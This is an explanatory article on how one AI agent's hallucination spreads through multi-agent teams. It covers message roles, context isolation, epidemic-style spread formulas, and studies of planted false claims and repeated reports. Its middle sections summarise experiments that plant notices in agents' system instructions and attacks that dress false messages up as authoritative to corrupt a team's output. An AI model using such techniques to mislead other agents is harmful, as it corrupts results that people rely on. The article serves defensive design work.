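# Keeping one AI agent's hallucination from spreading to the agents it works with

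## What does it mean to treat another agent's output as external input?

Hallucination propagation happens when one AI agent passes a false or unsupported statement to other agents, which then rely on it. It arises in multi-agent systems, where several language models divide a task and work from one another's text. One proposed remedy is to have each agent treat what the others send as external input, which may be wrong, rather than as its own earlier conclusion or an order it must follow. Treating output this way can involve three design decisions, and a developer can make any one of them without the other two.

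In an invented example, four agents prepare a short note on a company's annual results, each working from the notes of the one before. The research agent makes the only original mistake when it reads the company's filing and reports revenue of $480 million instead of $408 million. The analyst agent compares this with last year's revenue of $400 million and calculates growth of 20%, when the true figure is 2%. The writer agent calls this "rapid expansion". The editor agent checks the draft against the analyst's notes, finds that they agree, and approves it.

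### Agents, contexts and roles

An agent here is a language model that acts over several steps, with a task, instructions and usually some tools (programs it can call, such as a web search). *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) describes a cycle of observing, deciding and acting, in which later decisions take earlier results into account. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software around it has to resend any history the agent needs as text. The context is all the text the model reads when it produces its next output, and the context window is the limit on the length of that text.

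The model's only record of an agent's past is the transcript, so it has nothing to check the transcript against.

Current interfaces organize a model's context into messages, each with a role that marks where the text came from. Peleg Pelc and colleagues list four roles: system (standing instructions), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (results that a program returned). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, adds a developer role for whoever builds the application. Software converts the messages into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model reads them as one continuous text. The role markers are labels inside that text and don't isolate one message from the next.

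The application, not the model, assigns each message's role. OpenAI notes that developers may even send "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated. If a developer places the research agent's sentence in the analyst's context under the assistant role, it appears as something the analyst said earlier.

Roles also determine whose instructions count. In OpenAI's ordering, system, developer and user messages can instruct the model, while assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority. This rule protects a model from following instructions on a web page, but it gives much less protection against a false statement such as "revenue was $480 million." Because the statement isn't an instruction, a model could believe it without breaking the rule.

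Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, comes closer to the idea of external input. It covers cases where Claude is an orchestrator, an agent that assigns subtasks to other agents (subagents) and combines their results. Whatever the subagents return counts as "conversational inputs", the same category as documents and search results, and Claude should judge how far to trust it. For example, Claude should trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but be sceptical of a low-quality website. Claude has to judge where a subagent's report falls between those two.

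A rule that treats subagents' reports as outside information covers messages in only one direction. The orchestrator acts as an operator or user towards its subagents, so its messages to them are instructions. If it writes to a subagent, "Revenue rose to $480 million; explain why," and the figure is false, the error arrives as part of a legitimate assignment.

### Errors about the world and errors about the source

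A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or has no support in the model's sources. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, distinguish factuality errors from faithfulness errors. A factuality error conflicts with facts about the world or invents facts that nobody can verify, as when a model asserts that Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone. A faithfulness error departs from the instructions or material the model received, or contradicts something else in the same answer. In one of their examples, the supplied text places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in central Africa's mountain ranges.

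Researchers define hallucination in different ways. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats faithfulness to the source as the opposite of hallucination, and factuality as a separate matter of world knowledge. Other researchers distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that these overlapping schemes are both still in use. The distinction between factuality and faithfulness is the useful one for a team of agents, because one agent's output becomes the next agent's source.

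Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, adapt the definitions to that situation. They count as an agent's evidence its instructions, its tool results, any documents it retrieved and also the messages that reached it from upstream agents. Where the task calls for an answer grounded in that evidence, a claim that the evidence contradicts or fails to support is a faithfulness error. A claim that contradicts the external reference for the task (here, the filing) is a factuality error. One claim can be both. Applied to the $480 million example, the definitions give this:

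| Agent | Reads | Writes | Faithful to what it read? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Filing: revenue of $408 million | Revenue of $480 million | No | No |
| Analyst | $480 million; last year's $400 million | Growth of 20% | Yes | No |
| Writer | Growth of 20% | "Rapid expansion" | Yes | No |
| Editor | The draft and the analyst's notes | The draft is accurate | Yes | No |

The research agent commits both kinds of error, while the three agents after it commit only the factuality error. A test that compares each agent's output with that agent's own context would therefore flag the research agent and pass the other three. Once the figure is passed on without the filing, someone has to check it against the filing or another independent source to find out that it is wrong.

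Xie and colleagues say an agent adopts a false claim if its output logically implies the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer stand without the claim. An agent that mentions the claim to reject it has not adopted it. By this definition, the writer has adopted the $480 million figure even though the finished note never states it, because "rapid expansion" has no other support. Searching the note for "480" might therefore miss the error.

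### Chain, orchestrator and group chat

A handoff, in the broad sense, is any point where one agent's output passes to another. Some toolkits use the word more narrowly. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* uses it to mean that a specialist agent takes over the conversation, as opposed to a manager keeping control and calling specialists as tools. The text the receiving agent can read at a handoff depends partly on the team's layout and partly on settings that can't be inferred from the layout's name.

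The agents in the example form a chain, in which they work in a fixed order and each starts from the previous agent's output. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns*, a guide for software architects, illustrates the chain with contract drafting, where one agent picks a template, another adapts the clauses, a third reviews the contract against regulations and a fourth assesses the risks. Microsoft advises against using a chain when early stages may produce poor output and there is no reasonable way to stop later stages from working on it.

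In Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building teams of agents, each agent in a chain receives the previous agent's full conversation by default, including both its input and its replies. A developer can switch this to replies only. If the filing was part of the research agent's input, the default setting would show the analyst both $408 million and $480 million, giving it a chance to notice the conflict, while the replies-only setting would show it just the $480 million.

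In the orchestrator layout, one agent assigns the subtasks and collects the results, and the subagents often know nothing of each other. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, runs each subagent in its own context window and returns only a summary to the main conversation. *Multi Agent*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect toolkit, describes two ways to connect agents. An agent called as a tool receives one string of input and returns only its last message, while an agent that receives a handoff sees the whole message history, except system messages, and adds its own messages to it. Under an orchestrator, the analyst in the example would probably never see the research agent's own words, only an assignment from the orchestrator that already included the $480 million figure.

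Shared context is a transcript, memory or file that several agents read. In a group chat, all the agents write to one growing thread, and an orchestrator picks who speaks next. In Microsoft's version, every agent sees the full history, so all four agents would have the $480 million figure in their contexts from the first turn after the research agent posted it. A shared memory or file can have much the same effect without any conversation. *Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which agents leave text in a shared store for others to pick up later, typically with a note of who added each entry and when.

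These layouts are now ordinary commercial software. Microsoft announced in *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (July 2026) that its versions of the chain, the group chat and the manager-led team were stable.

### What enters, in whose name, and whether anyone checks it

Whether a system treats another agent's output as external input depends on what enters the receiver's context, whose name it appears under, and whether anyone checks it before the receiver relies on it. None of the layouts amounts to this treatment on its own.

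An agent can receive everything the sender read and wrote, or only its last message, a summary, or a form with fixed fields. Giving each agent its own context and letting only chosen material pass is called context isolation. Claude Code's subagents, for example, have separate context windows, which keep search results and logs out of the main conversation. A system can isolate its agents thoroughly and take no other precaution, but limiting what passes would not stop the revenue error, because the figure is exactly what the orchestrator asked for. Letting more through could have stopped it. If the research agent had been required to send the relevant line of the filing with its figure, the analyst would have had both $408 million and $480 million to compare.

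Roles and labels determine who a piece of text is attributed to. The research agent's sentence can appear in the analyst's context as the analyst's own earlier statement, a user message, a tool result, or a quotation that opens with "The research agent reports". A tool result or a clearly marked quotation keeps the sentence from looking like the analyst's own work without giving it the user's authority. A user message also separates the sentence from the analyst's work, and OpenAI describes the user role as, among other things, a catch-all for data that developers want to give the model. But unquoted text in a user message can also count as an instruction, so placing the sentence there may give it the user's authority.

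Multi-agent systems can easily default to treating another agent's output as internal. In one of Microsoft's sample chains, the reviewer agent is told to comment on "the previous assistant message", even though a different agent, the writer, produced it. Agents in a group chat can also read every message without verifying any of them, even when each message is labeled with its author.

In the example, attribution would have mattered at the first handoff. If the analyst's context had labeled the $480 million as the research agent's report on a filing, the label would not have corrected the number, but it would have given the analyst a reason to ask for the filing before dividing by $400 million. Whether models act on such a reason is an empirical question. The answer depends partly on what researchers call the self-correction blind spot, the gap between how often a model corrects an error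 presented as someone else's and how often it corrects the same error presented as its own.

Of the three, only checking compares the claim with anything. The receiver, another agent, or a plain program can do it, and it requires neither isolation nor correct labels. For example, a program between the research agent and the analyst could search the filing for every dollar amount in a message and hold the message back if any amount is missing. It would stop the $480 million figure, unless the same figure appears elsewhere in the filing, even in a system that puts the whole transcript into the analyst's context under the assistant role.

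The editor in the example did check the draft, reading it carefully and comparing it with the analyst's notes. They agreed because both relied on the same wrong figure. The editor needed the filing to catch the error, but nobody had sent it.

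## How does a false claim spread through shared context?

The editor in the revenue example approved a wrong figure because everything it had read was based on the same mistake. Xie and colleagues use mathematics from the study of epidemics to describe how a team gets into that position. They follow one false claim, such as "revenue was $480 million", and calculate the chance that each agent has adopted it, by stating it or relying on it, after each round of messages.

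### The chance of adoption in each round

The calculation needs a map of who reads whom, and two rates. The chance that agent i holds the claim in the next round is:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t.
- aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent j's output enters agent i's context, and 0 if it doesn't.
- β is the probability that one sender holding the claim gets one reader to adopt it in one round.
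- δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it by the next round, whether it forgets the claim, corrects itself or checks a source.
- ∏ⱼ means multiplying the bracketed term over all the agents that agent i reads.

The part before the plus sign covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it, and the rest covers an agent that doesn't hold it yet. Each sender holding the claim tries once per round to pass it on, and fails with probability 1 − β. The product of these failure probabilities is the probability that all the senders fail, so 1 minus that product is the probability that at least one succeeds. Multiplying is valid only if the tries are independent, which is doubtful when the senders are repeating one another.

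Xie and colleagues estimated β = 0.37 for five agents that all read each other. At that value, an agent that reads one sender holding the claim has a 37% chance of adopting it in that round. If three senders hold it, the chance that all three fail to pass it on is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or 25%, so the chance of adoption is 75%. The estimate of δ for the same group is 0.025. With these values, if one of the five agents starts with the claim, each of the other four has a 37% chance of holding it after one round and about a 73% chance after two, because by the second round they may also be reading it in each other's messages.

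Each kind of protection changes a different term in the formula. Context isolation removes links, so some of the aᵢⱼ go from 1 to 0. A gate, a check at a handoff that can hold back, return or label a claim, lowers β. Correction raises δ. An agent linked to three senders that hold the claim has a 75% chance of adopting it in a round. Cutting those links to one lowers the chance to 37%, while keeping all three and halving β lowers it to 46%. Correction has a limited effect because an agent that drops the claim keeps reading agents that still hold it. If δ in the five-agent group rose tenfold, to 0.25, the formula would still settle at about a 74% chance of each agent holding the claim.

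### The threshold for growth

The formula also gives a rough test of whether a small error will grow. When few agents hold the claim, all the probabilities are small, and the chance that at least one sender succeeds is close to the sum of their separate chances. The update for the whole team then simplifies to:

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ) I + βA] s(t)

Here s(t) is the list of all the agents' probabilities, A is the table of links aᵢⱼ, and I is the identity matrix. Over many rounds, the claim grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. The factor is greater than 1 when βρ(A) > δ, so an error grows if agents pass it along the links faster than they drop it.

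Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from runs with five agents over five rounds. The table adds ρ(A), calculated from each layout.

| Layout | β | δ | ρ(A) | βρ(A) | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All read each other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | 98% |
| Hub and four workers | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92% |

The chain is well below the threshold, yet the claim still reached 92% of its agents. In the paper's appendix, the chain's links run only forward, from each agent to the next, so a claim can't circulate and multiply. It stops after four handoffs, which is why ρ(A) is zero. But the threshold concerns growth over many rounds, and a chain of five agents finishes long before that. In a chain, the claim's spread depends on whether it survives each handoff. With β at 0.92, it would get through four handoffs in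 a row about 72% of the time. The revenue example is also a one-way chain, so a developer who relied on the threshold would wrongly conclude that the $480 million figure was harmless.

The threshold can also overstate the risk of spread. When Xie and colleagues put a layer between the agents to check claims, β fell to between 0.04 and 0.07. The claim should still have spread, because βρ(A) remained greater than δ, but only 4% to 18% of the agents held it when the runs ended. Transmission was too slow for the claim to get far in a short task. Xie and colleagues describe the threshold as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated prediction.

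The values in the table also call for caution. The "claim" in those runs was a meaningless random codeword, and an agent counted as having adopted it if its output contained an exact copy. β therefore measures copying, which is weaker than believing a claim or building on it. The researchers ran 20 trials per layout and fitted two adjustable numbers to four data points. Their calculation also started every agent at the same average level, although in the actual runs the codeword started with one agent. So a close fit doesn't show that the codeword moved along the links as the formula describes. The estimates of β also range from 0.37 to 0.92 for the same kind of codeword, so β depends on the layout too and can't be a fixed property of a claim or a language model.

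### A planted notice in six toolkits

Xie and colleagues also tested a meaningful claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They planted it in teams of three or four agents in six toolkits and tracked its spread. By the end, every agent had adopted the notice in five of the toolkits, and an average of 89% had in LangChain. The notice spread one agent at a time in chains. In hub layouts, it spread quickly to the workers once the hub had adopted it, and in group chats it reached everyone almost at once.

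Some of these teams had a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not stop the notice. Like the editor in the revenue example, the reviewer in the LangChain team saw only what the earlier agents had produced.

In CrewAI and LangGraph, two toolkits with a manager and several workers, a notice planted with the manager infected 100% of the team. A notice planted with a worker infected 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The layout explains at least part of this gap, since a worker's claim can reach the other workers only if the manager adopts it and passes it on. But a manager's messages also arrive as assignments, which workers are supposed to follow, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the manager's central position from the effect of its authority.

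Later interventions also left more erroneous text to clean up. Xie and colleagues counted the rounds of such text that had built up before someone intervened, and found an average of 1.0 when the intervention came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. They call this "consensus inertia" and argue that a late correction has to overcome all the work that is consistent with the error. That may be true, but the count doesn't establish it, because it would rise with delay even if the agents accepted every correction immediately. In the revenue example, a correction before the analyst starts changes one number, but once the writer has finished, someone also has to withdraw the 20% growth rate and the phrase "rapid expansion".

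### The standing of the claim

All the experiments with the notice are limited as evidence about hallucination because Xie and colleagues planted the notice in an agent's system instructions, which a model is supposed to treat as authoritative. The results show how thoroughly a team passes on a claim that one agent had every reason to accept, but they don't show how a team responds to a claim that one of its agents made up.

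Another experiment in the same study is closer to that situation. The researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it corrupted the team's final product. They ran each combination of toolkit and task 60 times. The corruption rate was near zero for almost all combinations, and the highest was 46.7%, for the MetaGPT toolkit on multi-step mathematics problems. In deliberate attacks that made the claim seem more authoritative, the rate was mostly 85% or higher in every toolkit except CrewAI.

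Comparing the planted notice with the plain messages suggests that a claim's apparent authority affects whether agents adopt it. This evidence is tentative because the two experiments used different claims, and the notice experiment counted the agents that adopted the claim, while the message experiment counted corrupted final products. Comparing plain with authoritative messages is fairer, since the researchers inserted both through the same channel. But text that an attacker has designed to persuade may differ from an honest mistake in more than its authority.

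If standing does have this effect, the developer can partly control it by choosing the role and label. In the formula, a claim that arrives as part of an assignment would probably have a higher β than the same claim quoted with the sender's name.

### Confidence and disagreement

A single β treats every claim and every sender alike. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, replaces it with a probability that varies from one message to the next:

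P = σ(w₁c − w₂D + w₃S)

In this formula, c is the sender's confidence in the claim, D is how much the sender and receiver disagree, and S is the influence the sender has because of its position in the network. The three w's are weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which converts any number into a probability. Under this rule, the analyst would be more likely to adopt "revenue was $480 million" than "revenue was perhaps $480 million, but the scan is hard to read". It would be less likely to adopt either if it had already read $408 million somewhere else.

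Jamshidi then tracks the share of each agent's claims that are hallucinated. The shares in one round are the previous round's shares multiplied by the matrix of these probabilities, plus any new errors. According to the paper, existing hallucinations shrink in every round if the spectral radius of that matrix is below 1. This condition has the same problem with one-way chains as Xie and colleagues' threshold. The matrix of a one-way chain has a spectral radius of zero, so the stated bound implies that every error vanishes after one round, when it would only have reached the second agent.

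In the experiments, six agents built on three language models answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds of discussion. Jamshidi divided the hallucination rate in the last round by the rate in the first, so a ratio above 1 means growth. Without planted errors, the ratio was 0.94 in one table and 1.00 in another, so the agents' own mistakes did not multiply. With planted errors, the ratio rose to 1.18 when the agents formed a ring, 1.37 when all of them read each other, and 1.45 in a network with a few highly connected hubs. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) reports that hallucination fell from one agent to the next along a chain, though accuracy also fell somewhat.

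The exact figures in Jamshidi's paper deserve little weight because its tables are inconsistent. The estimated number of further errors each hallucination causes in clean runs is 0.34 in one table and 0.04 in another, and one of the three models is listed as Qwen3.8-Max in most tables but as Qwen2.5-7B in one. The ordering of the layouts is more believable because it fits the hub results from the toolkits and the formula, in which more links give agents more chances to adopt a false claim.

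### Repetition as corroboration

In the paper's introduction, Jamshidi describes a more specific danger, in which an agent sees the same unsupported claim in several messages, takes the agreement as evidence, and becomes more confident than any single message would have made it. The adoption formula has no term for this effect, and none of the experiments isolates it.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested it directly in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, although with news reports instead of messages between agents. They invented people and false claims about them, then asked language models to judge each claim true or false. Without any report, the models accepted almost none. The researchers also showed the models either one report or three identical reports under the names of different outlets. The last column below applies the rule of independent tries to the result for one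 report.

| Model | Accepted after one report | Accepted after three identical reports | Expected if each report worked independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 17% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 95% |

For the two small models, repetition raised acceptance far more than independent tries would have. Agreement between reports seems to have counted as evidence in its own right for these models. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was smaller than independence would predict, and was not statistically significant. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) also found that the combined effect of successive pieces of evidence was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. The product in Xie and colleagues' formula can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the model that reads the messages. Adding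 more copies sometimes reduced acceptance, which fell back to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4 with ten identical reports.

When all three reports came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%, so the variety of apparent sources mattered as well as the number of reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording, and accepted every claim when the three reports used different words. A team of agents can easily produce both apparent variety in sources and differences in wording. The analyst, the writer and the editor each restate the revenue figure in their own words and under their own names, although all three got it from the research agent.

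Telling models that the reports had a common origin helped only some of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when a note explained that the identical reports were reprints of one story, but the results for Llama 3.2 and phi4 didn't change significantly. The note was less effective when the reports were paraphrases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted 36% of those claims.

Some newer models weight related reports very accurately when told how closely the reports depend on one another. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports from two sources and told them exactly how closely each source's reports depended on one another, which determined the correct weight for each set. In one condition, three agreeing reports from the same source were worth 1.702 independent ones. Claude Opus 5.5 weighted them as 1.700 and GPT-6.1 Sol as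 1.702. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, running without extended reasoning, did much worse, counting three complete duplicates as about 2.9 reports instead of one.

When an orchestrator counts votes, it matters a lot whether agents reached their answers independently or copied them. Suppose four agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 90% of the time, and both answers were equally likely at the start. If the agents worked independently and all agree, the odds that they are right are 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 to 1, or 6,561 to 1. If three of them merely repeated the first, the vote is still unanimous, but the odds are only 9 to 1. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem, in which one early, confident and wrong message produces many votes that look like separate judgements.

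An orchestrator could discount the repeated votes if it knew where they came from, and results from Shao and colleagues suggest that the best current models would do so accurately. But those models had a complete description of which reports shared a source. An orchestrator that receives only each agent's final message may see three statements that revenue was $480 million, without any indication that only one agent opened the filing.

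## Do errors grow or fade as they pass from agent to agent?

Researchers have seen errors both grow and fade. Xie and colleagues found that a planted claim reached nearly every agent in a team, while *Hallucination Cascade* reports that hallucination decreases from one agent to the next along a chain. These results conflict less than they seem, because the studies count different things as errors and differ in how easily later agents can notice them.

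### A score that falls along the chain

For *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi and three co-authors ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. Each agent received the original prompt and any earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. Nobody planted errors in these runs, so any hallucinations came from the models themselves.

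To score an answer, the researchers split it into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately. A program compared each claim with a list of reference facts, and a language model judged whether the claim had support. Each claim received a graded score, and the answer's hallucination score, between 0 and 1, is an average of these. A score of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the claims are false. A true claim can also score badly if the reference list contains nothing similar.

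In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. Factual accuracy, a separate measure, also fell slightly in the longer chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Average hallucination scores varied more by topic than by position in the chain, ranging from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes.

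The researchers also matched each claim with the most similar claim in the next answer, to see what had happened to it:

| What happened to the claim | Share of transitions |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Weakened, so that it scored as less of a hallucination | 19.4% |
| Preserved as a hallucination | 21.3% |
| Amplified | 7.3% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Overcorrected (a true claim distorted or needlessly removed) | 3.8% |
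| Transformed | 1.6% |

Corrected and weakened claims make up 54.6% of the total, and deleted and overcorrected claims make up 15.2%. The deletions help explain how hallucination and accuracy could both fall, since an agent that cuts details will lose some true ones.

### The model changed with the position

The chains used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. The paper's averages imply that the models always worked in that order in the main runs.

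| Position | Score in two-agent chains | Score in three-agent chains | Model with a matching average | That model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.412643 | 0.422485 | GPT-5.3 | 0.417564 |
| Second | 0.345248 | not reported | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.348514 |
| Third | none | 0.272413 | LLaMA-3-70B | 0.272413 |

GPT-5.3's average is the mean of the two first-agent scores, and LLaMA's equals the third-agent score to all six decimals. The 500 chains contain 500 first agents, 500 second agents and 250 third agents. If GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA gave 500, 500 and 250 answers respectively, the weighted average of their scores is 0.360914, exactly the overall average in the paper.

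Comparing the first and last agents therefore also means comparing GPT-5.3 with LLaMA. LLaMA might have scored 0.27 without reading another agent's answer. The paper's single-agent baseline doesn't rule this out because it appears to come from GPT-5.3, whose averages as first agent match the baseline's hallucination score of 0.417 and accuracy of 0.792. The paper reports no single-agent baseline for LLaMA.

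Another table covers all six possible orders of the three models. It gives only the final scores, but these are still useful because each model comes last in two of the orders.

| Last agent | Final hallucination score in the two orders | Factual accuracy in the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

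GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it went first and 0.332 when it went last, a fall of 0.086 with no change of model. LLaMA averaged 0.267 in the last position, another 0.065 lower. On these figures, a little over half of the fall along the chain came from working on earlier answers, and the rest came from switching models. GPT-5.3's accuracy was almost the same in both positions (0.792 and 0.790), so the apparent loss of accuracy may come mostly from ending the chain with a different model.

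This division is only a rough estimate, because it is unclear whether the table comes from separate runs. For the order used in the main runs, the table's time of 33.72 seconds is exactly the sum of the three models' average times in those runs, but its hallucination score is 0.263 instead of 0.272. The paper's design also includes planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, which would have been useful here, but its results section gives no figures for them.

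### The same question with and without an error

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) had the same team of agents answer each question twice, once normally and once with an inserted error, such as a changed name, date or quantity. The models, layout and settings stayed the same, so a change of model can't explain the result. A separate model, the observer, compared each agent's input and output across the two runs and scored the differences in four categories: factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task.

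From these differences, the researchers estimated how strongly each agent passes on a change in its input. Their model multiplies these rates along every route from the error to the final answer, then adds up the routes:

change in the final answer = sum over all routes of (size of the error × the pass-on rates along that route)

The full version uses matrices instead of single rates, because one kind of error in the input can produce another kind in the output.

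An error can grow across a team even though every agent reduces it. Suppose each agent passes on 0.8 of the change it receives. In a chain of three agents, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, of the change reaches the end. If the first agent instead writes to two reviewers and an editor reads both, each of the two routes contributes 0.51 to the final text, for a total of 1.02, slightly more than the original error. Because the sum covers a fixed number of steps, the method also works for one-way chains, where Xie and colleagues' threshold fails.

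Yu and colleagues tested three Qwen models in six layouts on questions that require facts from several documents. When they put an error into the agents' shared input, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When they gave the error to only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The drop from a shared error also varied with the layout. One model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when its agents formed a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a layout with rounds of feedback.

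The small loss from a single agent's error is encouraging, but that result doesn't apply directly to the revenue example. Other agents that read the shared input still had a clean copy of it, whereas the later agents in the revenue chain had none.

The model was better at ranking conditions by how much they would change the final output than at predicting the size of the change. Its rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final output directly from the inserted error. Its predictions of size were typically off by 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26.

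In another test, the researchers disabled one agent and tried to identify it from the differences between runs. Picking the agent with the largest change was correct 43% of the time. Subtracting the changes each agent inherited from earlier ones raised the success rate to 77%. However, the disabled agent produced only a placeholder, which is easier to spot than a plausible wrong number.

The observer is a weak point in this evidence. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, its scores agreed with those of two stronger models at 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for hallucinations. The predictions also relied on an older scoring procedure, in which the observer was told about the inserted error and instructed to ignore it. This may have influenced its scores, so the 0.84 correlation could be too high.

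### Right answers lost in discussion

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, followed individual answers through discussions in ChatEval. In this system, a "Math Expert", a "Logic Expert" and a "Critical Thinking Expert" speak in turn for two rounds, and a further agent extracts the final answer. All four agents ran on GPT-4.1, and they worked on 400 school mathematics problems. The researchers compared the Math Expert's first answer with the final one in the 371 cases where they could read a number from the first answer.

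The discussion corrected 6 of the 21 wrong first answers (29%), while 36 of the 350 right ones ended wrong (10%). A wrong answer was therefore more likely to be corrected than a right one was to become wrong, but accuracy still fell because far more of the first answers were right.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in single models that revise their own answers. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that become right, and h the share of right answers that become wrong, then:

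change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

The discussion helps only if a is below r/(r + h). With the rates from the mathematics problems, the break-even point is about 74%, and the Math Expert started at 94%. An editor with these rates would make a researcher's work worse if the researcher's accuracy was already above about 74%, and would improve it otherwise.

*Correction and Corruption* (2026) gives a larger example. For each of 500 arithmetic problems, the researchers showed one model, Llama 3.2, a worked solution by another, Mistral.

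| | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEval discussion | 36 of 350 (10%) | 6 of 21 (29%) | 94% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 shown Mistral's solution | 114 of 419 (27%) | 32 of 81 (40%) | 84% | 67% |

When the two models swapped roles on the same problems, 263 wrong answers became right and only 10 right ones became wrong. A handoff can therefore improve or damage the result, depending on which model reads and which writes. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that in debates between models, answers changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right.

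A correct answer can be lost without another agent's false claim replacing it. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, someone has 3 apples, 5 bananas and 6 oranges and eats 2 pieces of fruit. The Math Expert and the last expert to speak both gave the correct answer, 12, but the final output was 10, so the error appeared only after the discussion. In an example of successful correction, the Math Expert first gave a difference in wages as −10, then changed its answer to 20 after later responses pointed out which pay rates the question was comparing.

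The 371 cases come from one run, but the overall loss was stable over three runs, in which ChatEval averaged 85% on the 400 problems, against 94% for a single agent with the same model and tools. Starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the results. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the single agent scored only 49%, which left plenty of errors to fix, yet ChatEval scored 4%. On a test of following written instructions, ChatEval raised the score from 63% to 85%. The rates of correction and loss vary between tasks, so a result on one kind of problem doesn't reliably predict the result on another.

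### Why the studies disagree

There is no general reason for discussion alone to move a team towards the truth or away from it. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves this for a simple model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer and adds its neighbours' latest answers to it. Suppose an agent's tally has 6 votes out of 10 for the right answer, and each of its five neighbours has a 60% chance of giving the right answer. The agent can expect 3 of the 5 new votes to be right, which brings its tally to 9 out of 15, still 60%. If all five neighbours happen to be wrong in a round, the agent's belief in the right answer drops to 40%. Some teams will therefore settle on the truth and others on an error, but the average belief in the right answer stays the same.

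The proof assumes that an agent's neighbours are, on average, exactly as well informed as the agent itself. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this proof with one by Hu and colleagues, which shows that debate can beat a majority vote under different assumptions. In practice, whether errors grow or fade probably depends on whether some agents are better informed than others, and on whether the others accept their answers.

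Later agents in *Hallucination Cascade* had a good chance of recognizing an error, because a language model has usually learned a good deal about photosynthesis and can check an earlier answer against that. It can't do this with the random codewords that Xie and colleagues tracked, or with a company's revenue that appears only in a filing. Each agent in *Hallucination Cascade* also had to write an updated version of the whole answer, which gave it a chance to change or drop a claim. An analyst calculating growth from a revenue figure doesn't get that chance, and the agents in *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), a study of planted errors in financial analysis, likewise build on the text they receive instead of revising it.

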